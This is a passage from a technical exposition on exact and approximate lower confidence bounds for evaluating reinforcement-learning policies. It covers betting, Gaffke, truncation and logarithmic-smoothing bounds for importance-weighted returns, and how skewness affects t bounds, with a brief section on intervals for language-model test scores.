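We return to the running example with beta-shaped returns and use a constant stake of 1.2. In the game for m = 0.55, a return of 0.80 multiplies the wealth by 1.30, and a return of 0.30 multiplies it by 0.70. After 100 returns, the wealth is about 60 in the game for m = 0.54 and about 19 in the game for m = 0.55. The procedure rejects 0.54 but not 0.55, so L is just under 0.55 and the candidate barely fails the safety test.

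I̲n practice, the gambler doesn't know the best stake in advance.

 Waudby-Smith and Ramdas therefore set it from the variance of the returns seen so far. In one-sided form, their rule is

λᵢ = √(2 ln(1/δ) / (n × estimated variance)),

with a cap at a fixed fraction of 1/m, such as three quarters. This gives L ≈ 0.549 at n = 100 and 0.584 at n = 1,000. The result depends slightly on the order of the returns, because early returns influence later stakes. Averaging the wealth over many random orders removes most of this effect.

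*On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) points out that Hoeffding's bound is a special case of betting, in which the gambler multiplies the wealth by exp(λ(X − m) − λ²/8) at each step. If J equals m, the first step of Hoeffding's proof shows that this factor has an expected value of at most 1. It is usually below 1, so the gambler loses wealth on average. In the running example, the expected wealth after 100 returns is about 0.08, compared with 1 in the fair game. The gambler needs a wealth of 20 to reject m in both games, so the average loss makes rejection harder.

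These betting bounds still rely on Markov's inequality, so they stay wider than the normal approximation even with large samples. As n grows, the margin from these stakes approaches √(2 ln(1/δ)) standard errors. At δ = 0.05 this is 2.45 standard errors below the sample mean, compared with 1.64 for the normal approximation, or about one and a half times as far.

### Bounds for small samples

Phan and colleagues look for exact bounds that work well with few observations, roughly 30 or fewer. They describe an upper bound; applying it to 1 − X and subtracting the result from 1 gives a lower bound.

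The method first assigns a score to every possible sample, such as the mean of its squared values. It then draws n uniform random numbers and sorts them. These stand in for the unknown values of the true distribution function F at the n sample points, which is valid because F(X) is uniform. Among all samples that score no higher than the observed one, the method finds the largest mean consistent with these values of F. It repeats the draw and the search 10,000 times, and the upper bound is the 1 − δ quantile of the results.

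The bound can fall below the true mean only if the observed sample is among the lowest-scoring fraction δ of samples. This happens with probability at most δ for any scoring rule chosen independently of the data. If the score is Anderson's bound, the new bound is never looser than Anderson's. In simulations with three distributions, scoring by the mean of squares gave a substantially tighter bound still. The calculation takes a few seconds with 50 observations. The new bound can improve on Anderson's only if both limits of the range are known, and the two are equal if only one limit is known.

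Phan and colleagues also mention a bound that Norbert Gaffke proposed in 2005. They call it "remarkably tight", but at the time nobody had proved that it was valid. Vlassis and Thomas proved its validity in July 2026, in *An Exact Distribution-Free Test for Means of Nonnegative Random Variables*.

Gaffke's lower bound is easy to describe:

1. Add a single 0 to the n returns.
2. Draw n + 1 random weights that sum to 1, with every such set of weights equally likely. (Drawing n + 1 exponential random numbers and dividing each by their total does this.)
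3. Compute the weighted average of the n + 1 values.
4. Repeat many times. L is the value below which a fraction δ of the averages fall.

The added 0 stands for a bad outcome that the sample may have missed. For returns that are always 0 or 1, the bound equals the Clopper–Pearson bound, the standard exact bound for a success rate since 1934.

In the running example, Gaffke's bound is about 0.560 at n = 100 and 0.589 at n = 1,000. It is the first exact bound here that is high enough to accept the candidate with 100 trajectories. The normal approximation gives about 0.567 at n = 100, so the guaranteed bound is only about 0.007 lower.

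The proof by Vlassis and Thomas requires the returns to be independent and non-negative. The returns don't have to be identically distributed, so the lower bound can apply to a log from several behaviour policies. It also doesn't require an upper limit on the returns.

### How much tighter the new bounds are

Abraham (2026), in *Exact, narrow and fast*, compared two-sided 95% intervals for outcomes of 0, ½ or 1, which might be the returns for failure, partial success and success. Abraham evaluated the intervals on every possible sample from each of 3,321 distributions over these values, so the results contain little or no simulation noise. The last column gives the lowest coverage across these distributions, where coverage is the share of samples whose interval contains the true mean.

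| Interval | Mean width, n = 5 | n = 10 | n = 30 | Lowest coverage, n = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaffke | 0.648 | 0.472 | 0.268 | 95.4% |
| Betting | 0.797 | 0.592 | 0.323 | 94.6% |
| Anderson | 0.802 | 0.648 | 0.426 | 99.1% |
| Hoeffding | 0.878 | 0.728 | 0.470 | 99.1% |
| Empirical Bernstein | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.847 | 100.0% |

The betting interval's 94.6% coverage comes from approximations in the calculation and does not contradict its guarantee. The empirical Bernstein interval is useless at the two smaller sample sizes, where it spans the whole range from 0 to 1. Gaffke's interval is 17 to 20% shorter than the betting interval. Student's t intervals are another 4 to 6% shorter on average, but for one distribution their coverage at n = 30 is only 31%.

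Ming, Ramdas and colleagues found the same ranking with larger samples in *A triply efficient finite-sample confidence interval for bounded means* (2026). They compared Gaffke's interval with several betting methods on five distributions, and Gaffke's was the shortest in every case. The betting methods included STaR-Bets (Voráček and Orabona, 2025), which recalculates the gambler's target during the game. They averaged only five runs per setting, but they also proved part of the ranking. For every possible sample, Gaffke's interval lies within the SymPol interval, a closed-form exact interval from *Combining e-values using demi-supermartingales* (2026). The SymPol interval lies within the betting interval that uses the best constant stake in hindsight.

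Ming and colleagues also prove that Gaffke's interval becomes as narrow as the normal interval as n grows. How quickly this happens depends on the variance. For returns spread evenly between 0 and 1, Gaffke's interval had a mean width of 0.122 at n = 100, while a normal interval would be about 0.113 wide. For returns concentrated around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.08, the corresponding widths were 0.048 and about 0.031 at n = 100, and 0.0109 and 0.0097 at n = 1,000.

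An earlier exact interval by Morgane Austern and Lester Mackey has the same limiting width, but it was much wider in these experiments. For evenly spread returns, it was 0.251 wide at n = 100 and 0.066 wide at n = 1,000, where Gaffke's was 0.037 wide. Ming and colleagues note that they calculated the Austern and Mackey interval approximately, which somewhat overstates its widths.

There seems to be little room to improve on Gaffke's bound. *On the Order-Conditional Optimality of Gaffke's Bound* (2026) proves that no valid bound that ranks the possible samples in the same order can be tighter. A bound that ranks them differently can be tighter, and Ming and colleagues construct an interval that is never wider than Gaffke's and is sometimes narrower, though the gain is small in practice. Computing time is no longer an obstacle, since Abraham's program finds the interval in less than a millisecond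 for returns that take a few known values.

These differences affect which policies a safety test accepts. In the running example, a test using the normal approximation accepts a candidate with a true expected return of 0.60 about 80% of the time. The test accepts the same candidate about 69% of the time with Gaffke's bound, about half the time with betting, and less than once in 1,000 tests with Hoeffding's bound.

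### Why exact bounds are conservative

An exact bound must be cautious enough for the least favourable distribution within the limits, so its error rate is below δ for most others. In the running example, Hoeffding's margin is about six standard errors, so L would exceed J in roughly one data set in a billion, although the user was willing to accept one in twenty.

Part of this caution comes from the proof and is avoidable. Even for a policy that returns 0 or 1 with equal probability, which has the largest possible variance, Hoeffding's bound is too high in only about 0.6% of samples of 100. Gaffke's bound uses more of the permitted error. Ming and colleagues simulated its underlying test at the 5% level with 30 observations from seven continuous distributions, and it wrongly rejected the true mean in 1.6 to 2.8% of samples, compared with 0.6 to 0.9% for the SymPol test.

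The rest is unavoidable for any bound with this guarantee. Suppose all 100 returns are exactly 0.6. The sample has no variation, so the normal approximation gives L = 0.6. But the policy might return 0.6 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so that J = 0.6p. The chance of seeing a hundred returns of 0.6 is then p¹⁰⁰, which is above 5% whenever p is above 0.9705. If a procedure reported more than 0.6 × 0.9705 ≈ 0.582 for this sample, it would be wrong more than 5% of the time for some policy of this kind. No exact 95% lower bound can therefore be higher than 0.582 here, and Gaffke's bound equals this limit. An engineer could justify a higher number only by adding an assumption, such as knowledge that the policy never fails completely.

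## What if importance weights make the largest possible value enormous?

A return lies between 0 and 1, but an importance-weighted return can be as large as the largest weight. Hoeffding's bound and the empirical Bernstein bound both subtract a term proportional to the largest possible value b, so they are useless when b is huge. b is often huge when the data come from another policy, because a trajectory's weight is a product with one factor per decision.

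### How the weights grow

In a longer version of the earlier example, each visitor sees twenty advertisements in a row, each either A or B. The behaviour policy β shows A or B with equal probability, and the evaluation policy π shows A with probability 0.9. Each A multiplies the weight by 1.8, and each B by 0.2.

A run with twenty As has a weight of 1.8²⁰, or about 127,000, but β produces one only about once in a million runs. A typical run has ten of each action and a weight of (1.8 × 0.2)¹⁰ ≈ 0.00004. Only about 2% of runs have a weight above 1, but the average weight is exactly 1.

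The average squared weight also grows with every decision. For one decision it is 0.5 × 1.8² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 1.64, and for twenty it is 1.64²⁰ ≈ 19,800. Dividing the number of trajectories by the average squared weight gives a rough effective sample size. By that measure, 100,000 trajectories from β are equivalent to about five from π.

Thomas and colleagues met the same problem in mountain car, a standard test task in which a car must get from the bottom of a valley to the top of a hill. They collected 100,000 trajectories of twenty decisions each. The largest ratio of action probabilities was just under 3, so an importance-weighted return could in principle reach about 2.5 billion. The largest weighted return they observed was about 316, and the mean was 0.191. With b = 2.5 billion, reducing the range term of the empirical Bernstein bound to 0.1 would take more than 200 billion trajectories.

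### Truncating the returns

Their solution is to choose a threshold c and replace every importance-weighted return above c by c:

Yᵢ = min(Xᵢ, c).

Yᵢ is never larger than Xᵢ, so its expected value is at most J. It also lies between 0 and c, so the empirical Bernstein bound applies to the Yᵢ with c in place of b. If Ȳ is their mean and V their sample variance, then

L = Ȳ − √(2V ln(2/δ) / n) − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

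is at most E[Y] with probability at least 1 − δ, and E[Y] ≤ J. The bound is exact, and b no longer appears in it. Thomas calls this the collapsed upper tail inequality.

The proof requires non-negative returns, because it uses 0 as the lower end of the range. The trajectories can come from several behaviour policies, and each return can then have its own threshold cᵢ. The ratios Yᵢ/cᵢ lie between 0 and 1, and their expected values are at most J/cᵢ. Dividing a lower bound on the average of these expected values by the average of 1/cᵢ therefore gives a lower bound on J.

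The formula also works in reverse. An engineer who cares about one particular baseline J₀ can set L = J₀ and solve for δ. With s = √(ln(2/δ)), this is a quadratic equation:

[7c / (3(n − 1))] s² + √(2V/n) s = Ȳ − J₀.

Its positive solution gives the confidence level 1 − 2 exp(−s²) at which the bound just reaches the baseline.

### Choosing the threshold

A high threshold makes the range term large, while a low one removes much of the mean. The twenty-advertisement example shows both effects. Suppose for simplicity that every return is 1, so that J = 1 and only the weights vary. With 100,000 trajectories, δ = 0.05, and the exact mean and variance in place of the sample's, the bound is as follows:

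| Threshold c | Mean after truncation | Variance term | Range term | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.159 | 0.013 | 0.002 | 0.144 |
| 200 | 0.363 | 0.056 | 0.017 | 0.290 |
| 1,000 | 0.524 | 0.132 | 0.086 | 0.306 |
| 10,000 | 0.809 | 0.428 | 0.861 | −0.48 |
| None (b ≈ 127,000) | 1.000 | 1.209 | 10.97 | −11.2 |

The best threshold c here is around 1,000, although anything from 600 to 1,500 does almost as well. The best c depends heavily on the amount of data. With only 1,000 trajectories, it is between 1 and 2, and L is about 0.01.

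In mountain car, Thomas and colleagues found the best threshold to be around 100. The range term is then only about 0.009.

Trying many thresholds on the data and keeping the one with the highest L does not give a valid bound. Each fixed c gives a bound that is too high in at most 5% of data sets, but the highest of many such bounds can be too high more often, just as the best-looking of twenty equally good policies tends to look better than it is. The proof also fails, because the inequality requires a range that does not depend on the returns.

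Thomas and colleagues therefore set aside 5% of the trajectories to choose c. For each possible c, they compute the mean and variance of the truncated returns in these trajectories, then put them into the formula for L with the number of trajectories in the remaining 95%. They choose the c, no smaller than 1, that gives the highest predicted bound, and compute the actual bound from the remaining 95%. The chosen c is random but independent of the trajectories used for the bound, so the guarantee holds.

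In his dissertation, Thomas sets aside one fifth of the data instead. This makes the variance term about 12% larger and the range term 25% larger than they would be with the whole data set, compared with 3% and 5% for the smaller split. But he can then choose c using four times as much data, which helps when large weights are rare, because a small sample may contain none of them. Thomas and colleagues call their way of choosing c ad hoc, and the best size for the split is still an open question.

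### Results in mountain car and advertising

On the 100,000 mountain-car trajectories, where the sample mean was 0.191, Thomas and colleagues obtained these 95% lower bounds:

| Method | Lower bound |
|---|---|
| Truncation | 0.154 |
| Anderson | 0.055 |
| Empirical Bernstein | −129,703 |
| Hoeffding | −5,831,000 |

The last two are worse than always reporting 0. (Working backwards from them gives b ≈ 1.5 billion, somewhat less than the 10^9.4 in the text of the paper, but the difference has no practical importance.)

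Anderson's bound does much better because it depends on the largest observed return, 316, not the largest possible one. At this sample size, it replaces the highest 0.43% of returns (about 430) with zeros. That lowers the average from 0.191 to 0.055, so about 70% of the estimate came from those 430 trajectories. Truncation at 100 keeps most of their contribution.

The second test used the advertising simulator with twenty decisions per visitor. Thomas and colleagues ran each policy a million times and found that the behaviour policy averaged 0.0765 clicks per visitor and the evaluation policy 0.086. With 2 million trajectories from the behaviour policy, the 95% lower bound for the evaluation policy was 0.077, just above the behaviour policy's true value. The website receives hundreds of thousands of visitors a day, so 2 million trajectories is roughly a week of traffic.

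The guaranteed improvement was less than 1%, which might not justify switching. After 3 million more trajectories from the old policy, the bound was 0.0803, a guaranteed improvement of about 5%. The true improvement was 12%. They then ran the new policy for a million trajectories and combined all 6 million. The paper gives the resulting bound as 0.81, which is almost ten times the policy's true value and appears to be a misprint for 0.081. Hoeffding's bound never rose above −22, even with 20 million trajectories.

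Thomas later needed much less data in another version of this simulation. With 100,000 trajectories, the lower bound on the new policy's click rate was 0.447% per decision, above the old policy's observed rate of 0.432%. The new policy's true rate was about 0.496%. Part of the reduction in data came from using a less variable estimator. It was a form of per-decision importance sampling that Thomas rearranged so that its values are never negative. The policies were different too, so the two experiments don't show how much the estimator alone contributed.

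In grid-world tests with up to 10,000 trajectories, Thomas found that truncation gave the highest exact bound in almost every case. Anderson's bound was sometimes higher with very few trajectories, when both were too low to be very useful. Hoeffding's bound and the empirical Bernstein bound never rose above zero, and one plot had a scale that went down to −6 × 10⁵⁸.

### Why there is no matching upper bound

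Truncation lowers the mean by an unknown amount. A lower bound on the truncated mean is still a valid lower bound on the original mean, but an upper bound would have to add the missing amount back. That amount cannot be determined from a sample, because it may come from values too rare to have appeared.

Suppose a procedure gives a valid 95% upper bound U for the mean of any non-negative variable, and apply it to n observations from some distribution F. Change F slightly, so that with a tiny probability ε the observation is a huge number M. A sample of n from the changed distribution contains no M with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is close to 1, and in that case it has the same distribution as a sample from F. But the changed mean is at least εM, and M can be as large as we like. To be valid for the changed distribution, U must be at least εM in at least 95% of its samples, and therefore in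 at least about 95% of samples from F. Letting M grow and then ε shrink shows that U must be infinite in at least 95% of samples from F.

Bahadur and Savage (1956) proved the original result of this kind in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*. It applies to families of distributions in which every mean is finite, every real number is the mean of some member, and any mixture of two members is also a member (Chen, 2023, *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems*). *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) concludes that when outcomes are unbounded in both directions, no distribution-free method can give a confidence interval of finite length. Similarly, according to *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* (2022), without a known bound on some moment, such as the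 variance, no test of whether the mean is zero can detect a difference more often than it raises a false alarm.

This result does not apply to lower bounds for non-negative variables, because a rare, huge value can only raise the mean. A rare value could lower the mean by a large amount only if it were far below zero.

The theorem does not strictly apply to importance-weighted returns, because they have a largest possible value, but a limit of 2.5 billion is little better than none. Thomas gets around the problem by replacing each return G with 1 − G before weighting it. Since G lies between 0 and 1, w(1 − G) is non-negative, and its expected value is 1 − J if β covers every action of π. If the truncation bound gives 1 − J ≥ 0.3, then J ≤ 0.7. The result is valid even without full coverage, because the expected value of w(1 − G) is then at most 1 − J. Subtracting wG from its largest possible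 value b would not work well, because b − wG is usually close to b and has a long lower tail.

### Clipping by the data

Léon Bottou and colleagues had proposed a similar method in 2013, although Thomas learned of it only after developing his own. Their threshold is the fifth-largest importance weight in the sample, and they set every weight at or above it to zero. They then apply the empirical Bernstein bound as though the threshold had been fixed in advance. Because they chose it from the sample, the bound is only approximate, as they acknowledge.

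Setting large weights to zero also discards more than truncation does. In the twenty-advertisement example with c = 1,000, it would leave a mean of 0.32 instead of 0.52. In Thomas's grid-world tests, the clipping bound was lower than the truncation bound in every experiment, even when both used the same estimator. Truncation was therefore tighter, and it also had the stronger guarantee. The tests don't show how much of the difference came from the better threshold and how much came from keeping part of each large return.

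### Dividing by the sum of the weights

Weighted importance sampling also limits the effect of large weights, but it is biased. Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues (2021), in *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting*, nevertheless derive an exact bound from it for contextual bandits. With x = ln(2/δ), it has the form

L = B × (weighted estimate − ε) − √(x / (2n)),

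with any negative result replaced by 0.

The term ε accounts for chance in the logged actions. It depends on how much the estimate could change if β redrew one action, and it is large when a few weights make up most of the total. The factor B, which is at most 1, corrects for the bias. It compares n with the smallest sum of weights that remains after removing one entry, so it falls when one entry has most of the weight. The last term is Hoeffding's margin for chance in the contexts, such as which visitors happened to arrive.

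To estimate ε and B, the computer keeps the logged contexts, draws new actions from β many times, and recomputes the weights. This simulation requires the behaviour policy's probabilities for every action in every logged context, but no new rewards.

The proof also requires that exactly one action in each context has a reward of 1 and all others have a reward of 0. This fits a classification task with one correct label, but not advertising, where a visitor might click on either advertisement or on neither. The current version of the paper corrects an error in the original proof of the bias term and leaves the experimental results unchanged.

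Kuzborskij and colleagues used the bound to pick the best of three policies. On an artificial problem with 5,000 logged decisions, they picked the best one every time, for an average reward of 1.000. Using a competing bound, which adds a small constant to the denominator of each weight and applies empirical Bernstein, gave an average of 0.710, rising to 0.900 with 20,000 decisions. On each of eight real data sets, the new bound gave an average of 0.90 or 0.91, and the competing bound mostly matched it on the larger ones. Using a doubly robust point estimate, which combines a reward model with importance weights, gave between 0.21 and 0.91.

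These results show that the bound ranks policies well, which is easier than being close to J. Even when π and β are identical, so that every weight is 1, the formula subtracts about 0.094 at the 95% level with 10,000 decisions, whereas Hoeffding's margin is 0.012. In 100 repetitions of a moderately difficult problem with the same number of decisions, none of the exact bounds that Kuzborskij and colleagues compared ever exceeded the true value, but none was tight.

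### Smoothing with a logarithm

A threshold treats a return of 1,000 and a return of 100,000 alike if both are above c. Sakhi, Aouali and colleagues (2024), in *Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning*, use a gradual reduction instead. They replace each importance-weighted return X by

ln(1 + λX) / λ,

where λ is a small positive number. With λ = 0.001, a value of 1 stays almost unchanged, 1,000 becomes about 693, and 100,000 becomes about 4,615. They state their result as an upper bound on costs. For returns, it becomes

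L = (1/λ) × { [δ × (1 + λX₁) × … × (1 + λXₙ)]^(1/n) − 1 }.

The factors are independent and each has expected value 1 + λJ, so their product has expected value (1 + λJ)ⁿ. By Markov's inequality, the product exceeds (1 + λJ)ⁿ/δ with probability at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the product is at most (1 + λJ)ⁿ/δ, and solving this inequality for J gives J ≥ L.

This is a betting bound. Dividing each factor by 1 + λm gives 1 + s(X − m) with the stake s = λ/(1 + λm), which is the gambler's payoff from the previous section. The stake is always below 1/m, so the gambler's wealth cannot become negative for any X ≥ 0, and the bound needs no b. Sakhi and colleagues present it for contextual bandits, but the proof requires only independent, non-negative values with expected value J, so it also holds for whole trajectories.

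They tested several bounds on a chess-endgame data set, treating each classification as a decision. The table shows how far each bound was from the true value, as a share of that value:

| Bound | 256 decisions | 4,096 decisions | 16,384 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-normalised (Kuzborskij and colleagues) | 100% | 47% | 26% |
| Clipping with empirical Bernstein | 92% | 33% | 14% |
| Clipping with the new inequality | 36% | 15% | 4.9% |
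| Logarithmic smoothing | 36% | 12% | 3.5% |

Most of the gain over the older clipping bound came from a better inequality, and the smooth curve added a little more. Like truncation, the clipping in the third row limits the product of weight and reward rather than the weight alone. Sakhi and colleagues prove that this clipping is the best choice for an inequality that uses only the mean and the average square.

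Logarithmic smoothing also gave the tightest bound across about 500 combinations of data set, policy and noise level. In 110 policy-selection trials, it never chose a policy worse than the behaviour policy, while selection by point estimates sometimes did. It needs no data split, because λ is set to 1/√n in advance. However, it requires all rewards to have the same sign, so it does not extend to doubly robust estimates, which can be positive or negative.

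### Bounds without a threshold

Gaffke's bound also needs only independent, non-negative values, and has no threshold or λ to choose. *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026) studies exact tests for non-negative values, which may be unbounded and even have infinite variance.

Gaffke's method automatically discounts isolated large values. Suppose one importance-weighted return is 316 and the other 99,999 are zero, so the sample mean is 0.00316. Gaffke's method takes its 95% bound from the 5% quantile of randomly weighted averages of the returns. The weight on the one large value is often small, and this quantile is about 5% of the sample mean. With a single observation, the 95% bound is 0.05 times that observation, which is what Markov's inequality gives. If many trajectories have similar large weights, the random averages vary less, and the bound moves closer to the mean.

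Gaffke's bound is also never lower than the logarithmic bound on the same data, whatever λ is. The logarithmic bound is a bet with a constant stake, and Ming and colleagues proved that Gaffke's bound is at least as tight as the bound from any such bet, for all non-negative values. The logarithmic bound's advantage is its simple, smooth formula, which a learning program can optimise directly.

For the twenty-advertisement example with 100,000 trajectories and J = 1, the bounds compare as follows:

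| Bound | Approximate L |
|---|---|
| Truncation, best c | 0.31 |
| Logarithmic smoothing, λ = 1/√n | 0.40 |
| Logarithmic smoothing, best λ | 0.57 |
| Gaffke, typical sample | 0.62 |

This is only one example, and the figures for the best c and the best λ are slightly optimistic because a user would not know those values in advance. Ming and colleagues simulated only values between 0 and 1, so their results don't show how quickly Gaffke's bound tightens when the weights are this uneven.

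Even the best of these bounds is far below 1, and part of the gap is unavoidable. The policy π shows A all twenty times in about 12% of its runs, but a log of 100,000 trajectories from β contains no such run about 91% of the time. If those runs had a return of 0 instead of 1, J would be 0.88, and the log would usually be the same.

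## What does the normal approximation assume, and which way does it err?

Unlike exact bounds, the normal approximation does not allow for rare values that the sample may have missed. Its error rate can be well below or well above δ, depending mainly on whether the returns have a long tail above or below their mean.

### The t bound

The central limit theorem concerns independent values X₁, …, Xₙ from one distribution with mean J and finite variance σ². As n grows, the distribution of √n(X̄ − J)/σ approaches the standard normal distribution, whatever the shape of the original one. In practice σ is unknown, so the sample standard deviation s takes its place:

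T = (X̄ − J) / (s/√n).

This is the studentised mean, and it has the same limit because s approaches σ. A standard normal variable has a 5% chance of exceeding 1.645, so with a large sample, X̄ − 1.645 s/√n exceeds J about 5% of the time.

With a small sample, s is itself uncertain. The usual bound therefore takes its multiple from Student's t distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal:

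L = X̄ − t(1−δ, n−1) · s/√n.

Here t(1−δ, n−1) is the 1−δ quantile of the t distribution with n−1 degrees of freedom. At δ = 0.05 it is 1.83 for 10 trajectories, 1.66 for 100 and 1.646 for 1,000.

In the running example, L is 0.60 − 1.66 × 0.02 ≈ 0.567 with 100 trajectories and about 0.590 with 1,000. With the same mean and standard deviation, L reaches the baseline of 0.55 with 46 trajectories, compared with about 390 for empirical Bernstein and 600 for Hoeffding. Thomas and colleagues also use the formula to predict the result of a future test, keeping X̄ and s from the existing data and replacing n with the planned number of trajectories.

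The t bound has an error rate of exactly δ if the returns are independent draws from one normal distribution. Returns between 0 and 1 are never normal, because a normal variable is unbounded. In practice, the method needs T to approximately follow its t distribution, which requires independent trajectories, a finite variance and enough data for the sample mean to be approximately normal.

The formula for the t bound does not include the range b, because the bound assumes that s already reflects how much the returns vary. Returns with fixed limits always have a finite variance, but if the limit is as large as 2.5 billion, the sample may have to be enormous before s is reliable. According to Thomas, statisticians often treat 30 observations as enough. Whether 30 is enough depends on how skewed the returns are.

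### The effect of skewness

The skewness γ is the average of ((X − J)/σ)³. It is zero for a symmetric distribution, positive if the long tail is above the mean and negative if it is below. Owen (2025), in *Coverage errors for Student's t confidence intervals*, restates a formula that Peter Hall published in 1988. For a lower bound at δ = 0.05 it gives

error rate ≈ 0.05 − 0.11 γ/√n,

plus smaller terms that shrink as 1/n. The constant 0.11 is (2z² + 1)φ(z)/6, where z = 1.645 and φ is the standard normal density. A long upper tail therefore makes the lower bound conservative, and a long lower tail makes it unsafe.

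This happens because X̄ and s are correlated. Suppose a policy usually does well but occasionally fails badly. A sample with too few failures has too high a mean and too small a standard deviation, so the bound subtracts too little when it should subtract more. With a long upper tail, the mean is too high when the sample contains unusually many large returns, but these also increase s, so the bound subtracts more. If σ were known, the effect of skewness would be about a quarter as large and in the opposite direction.

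If the returns in the running example follow the beta distribution used earlier, their skewness is about −0.29, and the error rate at n = 100 is about 5.3%. Returns can be much more skewed when a policy either succeeds or fails. If a policy succeeds 95% of the time, with a return of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the skewness is −4.1, and the formula gives an error rate of 9.5% with 100 trajectories. The exact rate is 11.8%, because L is above 0.95 whenever the sample contains two failures or fewer. The error rate is only 1.1% for a policy that succeeds 5% of the time, but engineers usually hope to approve policies that succeed most of the time.

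According to the formula, it takes about 121γ² trajectories, where γ is the skewness, to bring the error rate within one percentage point of 5%. Thirty are enough only if the skewness is between −0.5 and 0.5, and the policy that succeeds 95% of the time needs about 2,000. *The Practical Scope of the Central Limit Theorem* (2021) gives an example with a skewness of 5.07, in which the normal approximation to the probability at the centre of the distribution is off by almost 0.05 with 50 observations and by more than 0.03 with 100.

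Tests of two-sided intervals can hide this problem. For the policy that succeeds 95% of the time, an upper bound of the same kind is wrong only 1.1% of the time. Together, the two bounds form a 90% interval that misses a seemingly tolerable 12.9% of the time, but the lower bound causes nearly all the misses. Owen shows that the terms in γ/√n cancel in a two-sided interval. That work was prompted by a 2023 simulation study in which t intervals had surprisingly accurate coverage, better than two bootstrap intervals. Such results don't show that a one-sided bound is equally accurate.

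It is possible to correct for skewness. The course notes *Second Order Accurate One-Sided Bounds* add

(2z² + 1) γ̂ s / (6n)

to the bound, where γ̂ is the skewness of the sample. At δ = 0.05 this is 1.07 γ̂ s/n, which lowers L by only 0.0006 in the running example with 100 trajectories. In a simulation with 20 observations from a distribution with skewness 2, the corrected bound was nearly always higher than the plain one, and its coverage was somewhat closer to the intended 90%. The derivation assumes a continuous distribution, so it doesn't cover returns that are always 0 or 1. The correction also fails if the sample contains nothing from the long tail, since γ̂ then gives no sign of it. One form of the bootstrap makes a similar correction.

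### Small tests of language models

Tests of language models often score each answer 0 or 1. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated such tests with 3 to 100 questions, drawing the model's true accuracy uniformly between 0 and 1 and then generating the answers. With 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals from the normal approximation contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time.

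Some of the misses occur when all the answers are right or all are wrong, because the standard deviation is then zero and the interval shrinks to a single point. If every accuracy is equally likely, this happens in 2 out of 101 tests when each test has 100 questions, and it accounts for about a quarter of the misses. With 10 questions per test, it happens in 2 out of 11.

A model that answers all 100 questions correctly gets a t bound of exactly 1. The exact Clopper–Pearson method gives a 95% lower bound of 0.970. Bowyer and colleagues consider that method too conservative and recommend either the Wilson interval, which gives 0.974, or a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior, which gives 0.971. The Wilson interval uses the standard error at each possible accuracy instead of at the observed accuracy, so it doesn't shrink to a point.

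The Bayesian intervals had almost perfect coverage in the main simulation, as expected, because the true accuracies came from the same uniform distribution that the intervals used as their prior. This coverage is also an average over weak and strong models, so it is a poor guide to the error rate for one particular model. When Bowyer and colleagues drew the true accuracies from other distributions, the Bayesian intervals generally did at least as well as the normal ones, especially with few questions.

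The critique concerns small samples. Bowyer and colleagues accept that normal intervals work well with thousands of independent questions, and they deliberately don't specify how many questions make the approximation safe.

### Importance weights and the sign of the returns

Importance-weighted returns usually have a long upper tail, which tends to make the t bound conservative. Thomas and colleagues found the same in a simulation with a skewed gamma distribution, but they caution that this is not guaranteed.

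In the earlier example with twenty advertisements and J = 1, a typical log of 100,000 trajectories has two runs with nineteen As and none with twenty. The sample mean is about 0.89, and the t bound is about 0.54. Gaffke's bound is 0.62, so here an exact bound is tighter than the approximate one. If the log also contained one run of twenty As, the sample mean would rise to about 2.16, but s would rise so much that the t bound would fall to 0.04.

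All this assumes that returns cannot be negative. Suppose the behaviour policy takes an action with probability 0.01 and the evaluation policy always takes it. The action gives a return of −1 with probability 0.5 and 0 otherwise, so J = −0.5.

The importance weight is 100 when the log contains the action and 0 when it does not. A weighted return is therefore −100 with probability 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, and otherwise 0. In a log of 100 decisions, the probability that every weighted return is 0 is

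0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61.

In that case X̄ = 0, s = 0 and L = 0, which is above −0.5. A single cost in the log brings L down to about −2.7, so the bound is wrong only when the sample is all zeros. The nominal 95% bound is wrong 61% of the time, and still about 12% with 1,000 decisions.

Adding 1 to every return changes the possible returns from -1 and 0 to 0 and 1, and raises J to 0.5. A weighted return is then 100 with probability 0.005, and otherwise 0. If every weighted return in the log is 0, then L = 0, which is below J. The bound is too high only if the log contains at least four weighted returns of 100, which happens about 0.2% of the time.

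It may seem odd that adding a constant matters so much. When the data come from the evaluation policy itself, it doesn't, because the mean and the bound both rise by exactly 1. But with importance weights, the constant is weighted too:

w(G + 1) = wG + w.

The weight w equals 1 on average but varies from decision to decision, so adding 1 to G changes the shape of the distribution as well as its mean. In this example, it turns a long lower tail into a long upper one.

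Engineers should therefore rescale returns so that the lowest possible value is 0 *before* applying the weights. Unlike the truncation bound, the t formula accepts values of either sign, so an engineer who skips this step gets no warning. Rescaling makes the bound safe here but not informative, because L is above 0 in only about 1% of logs of this size.

The skewness in this example is about −14 before rescaling and +14 after. With 100 decisions, the skewness formula predicts error rates of 20% and −10%. An error rate can't be negative, so the formula is useful here only for the direction of the error. By the 121γ² rule, either version would need about 24,000 decisions to have an error rate close to 5%.

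Weighted importance sampling is unaffected by the added constant, because the weights in the numerator and denominator cancel. But this also means that rescaling cannot protect it. Thomas wrote in 2015 that it was unclear how to combine this estimator with the t bound without bootstrapping its variance. A common approximation for the standard error is

√(Σ wᵢ²(Gᵢ − Ĵ)²) / Σ wᵢ,

where Ĵ is the weighted estimate. In the example, the log contains the action at least once, but never with a cost, about 24% of the time. The standard error is then zero, and L is too high under either coding. In another 37% of logs the action never appears, so there is no estimate at all.

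### Plug-in and doubly robust estimators

The normal approximation also applies to many estimators that are not simple averages. If √n(Ĵ − J) approaches a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance V, and V̂ is a good estimate of V, then Ĵ − 1.645 √(V̂/n) is an approximate 95% lower bound.

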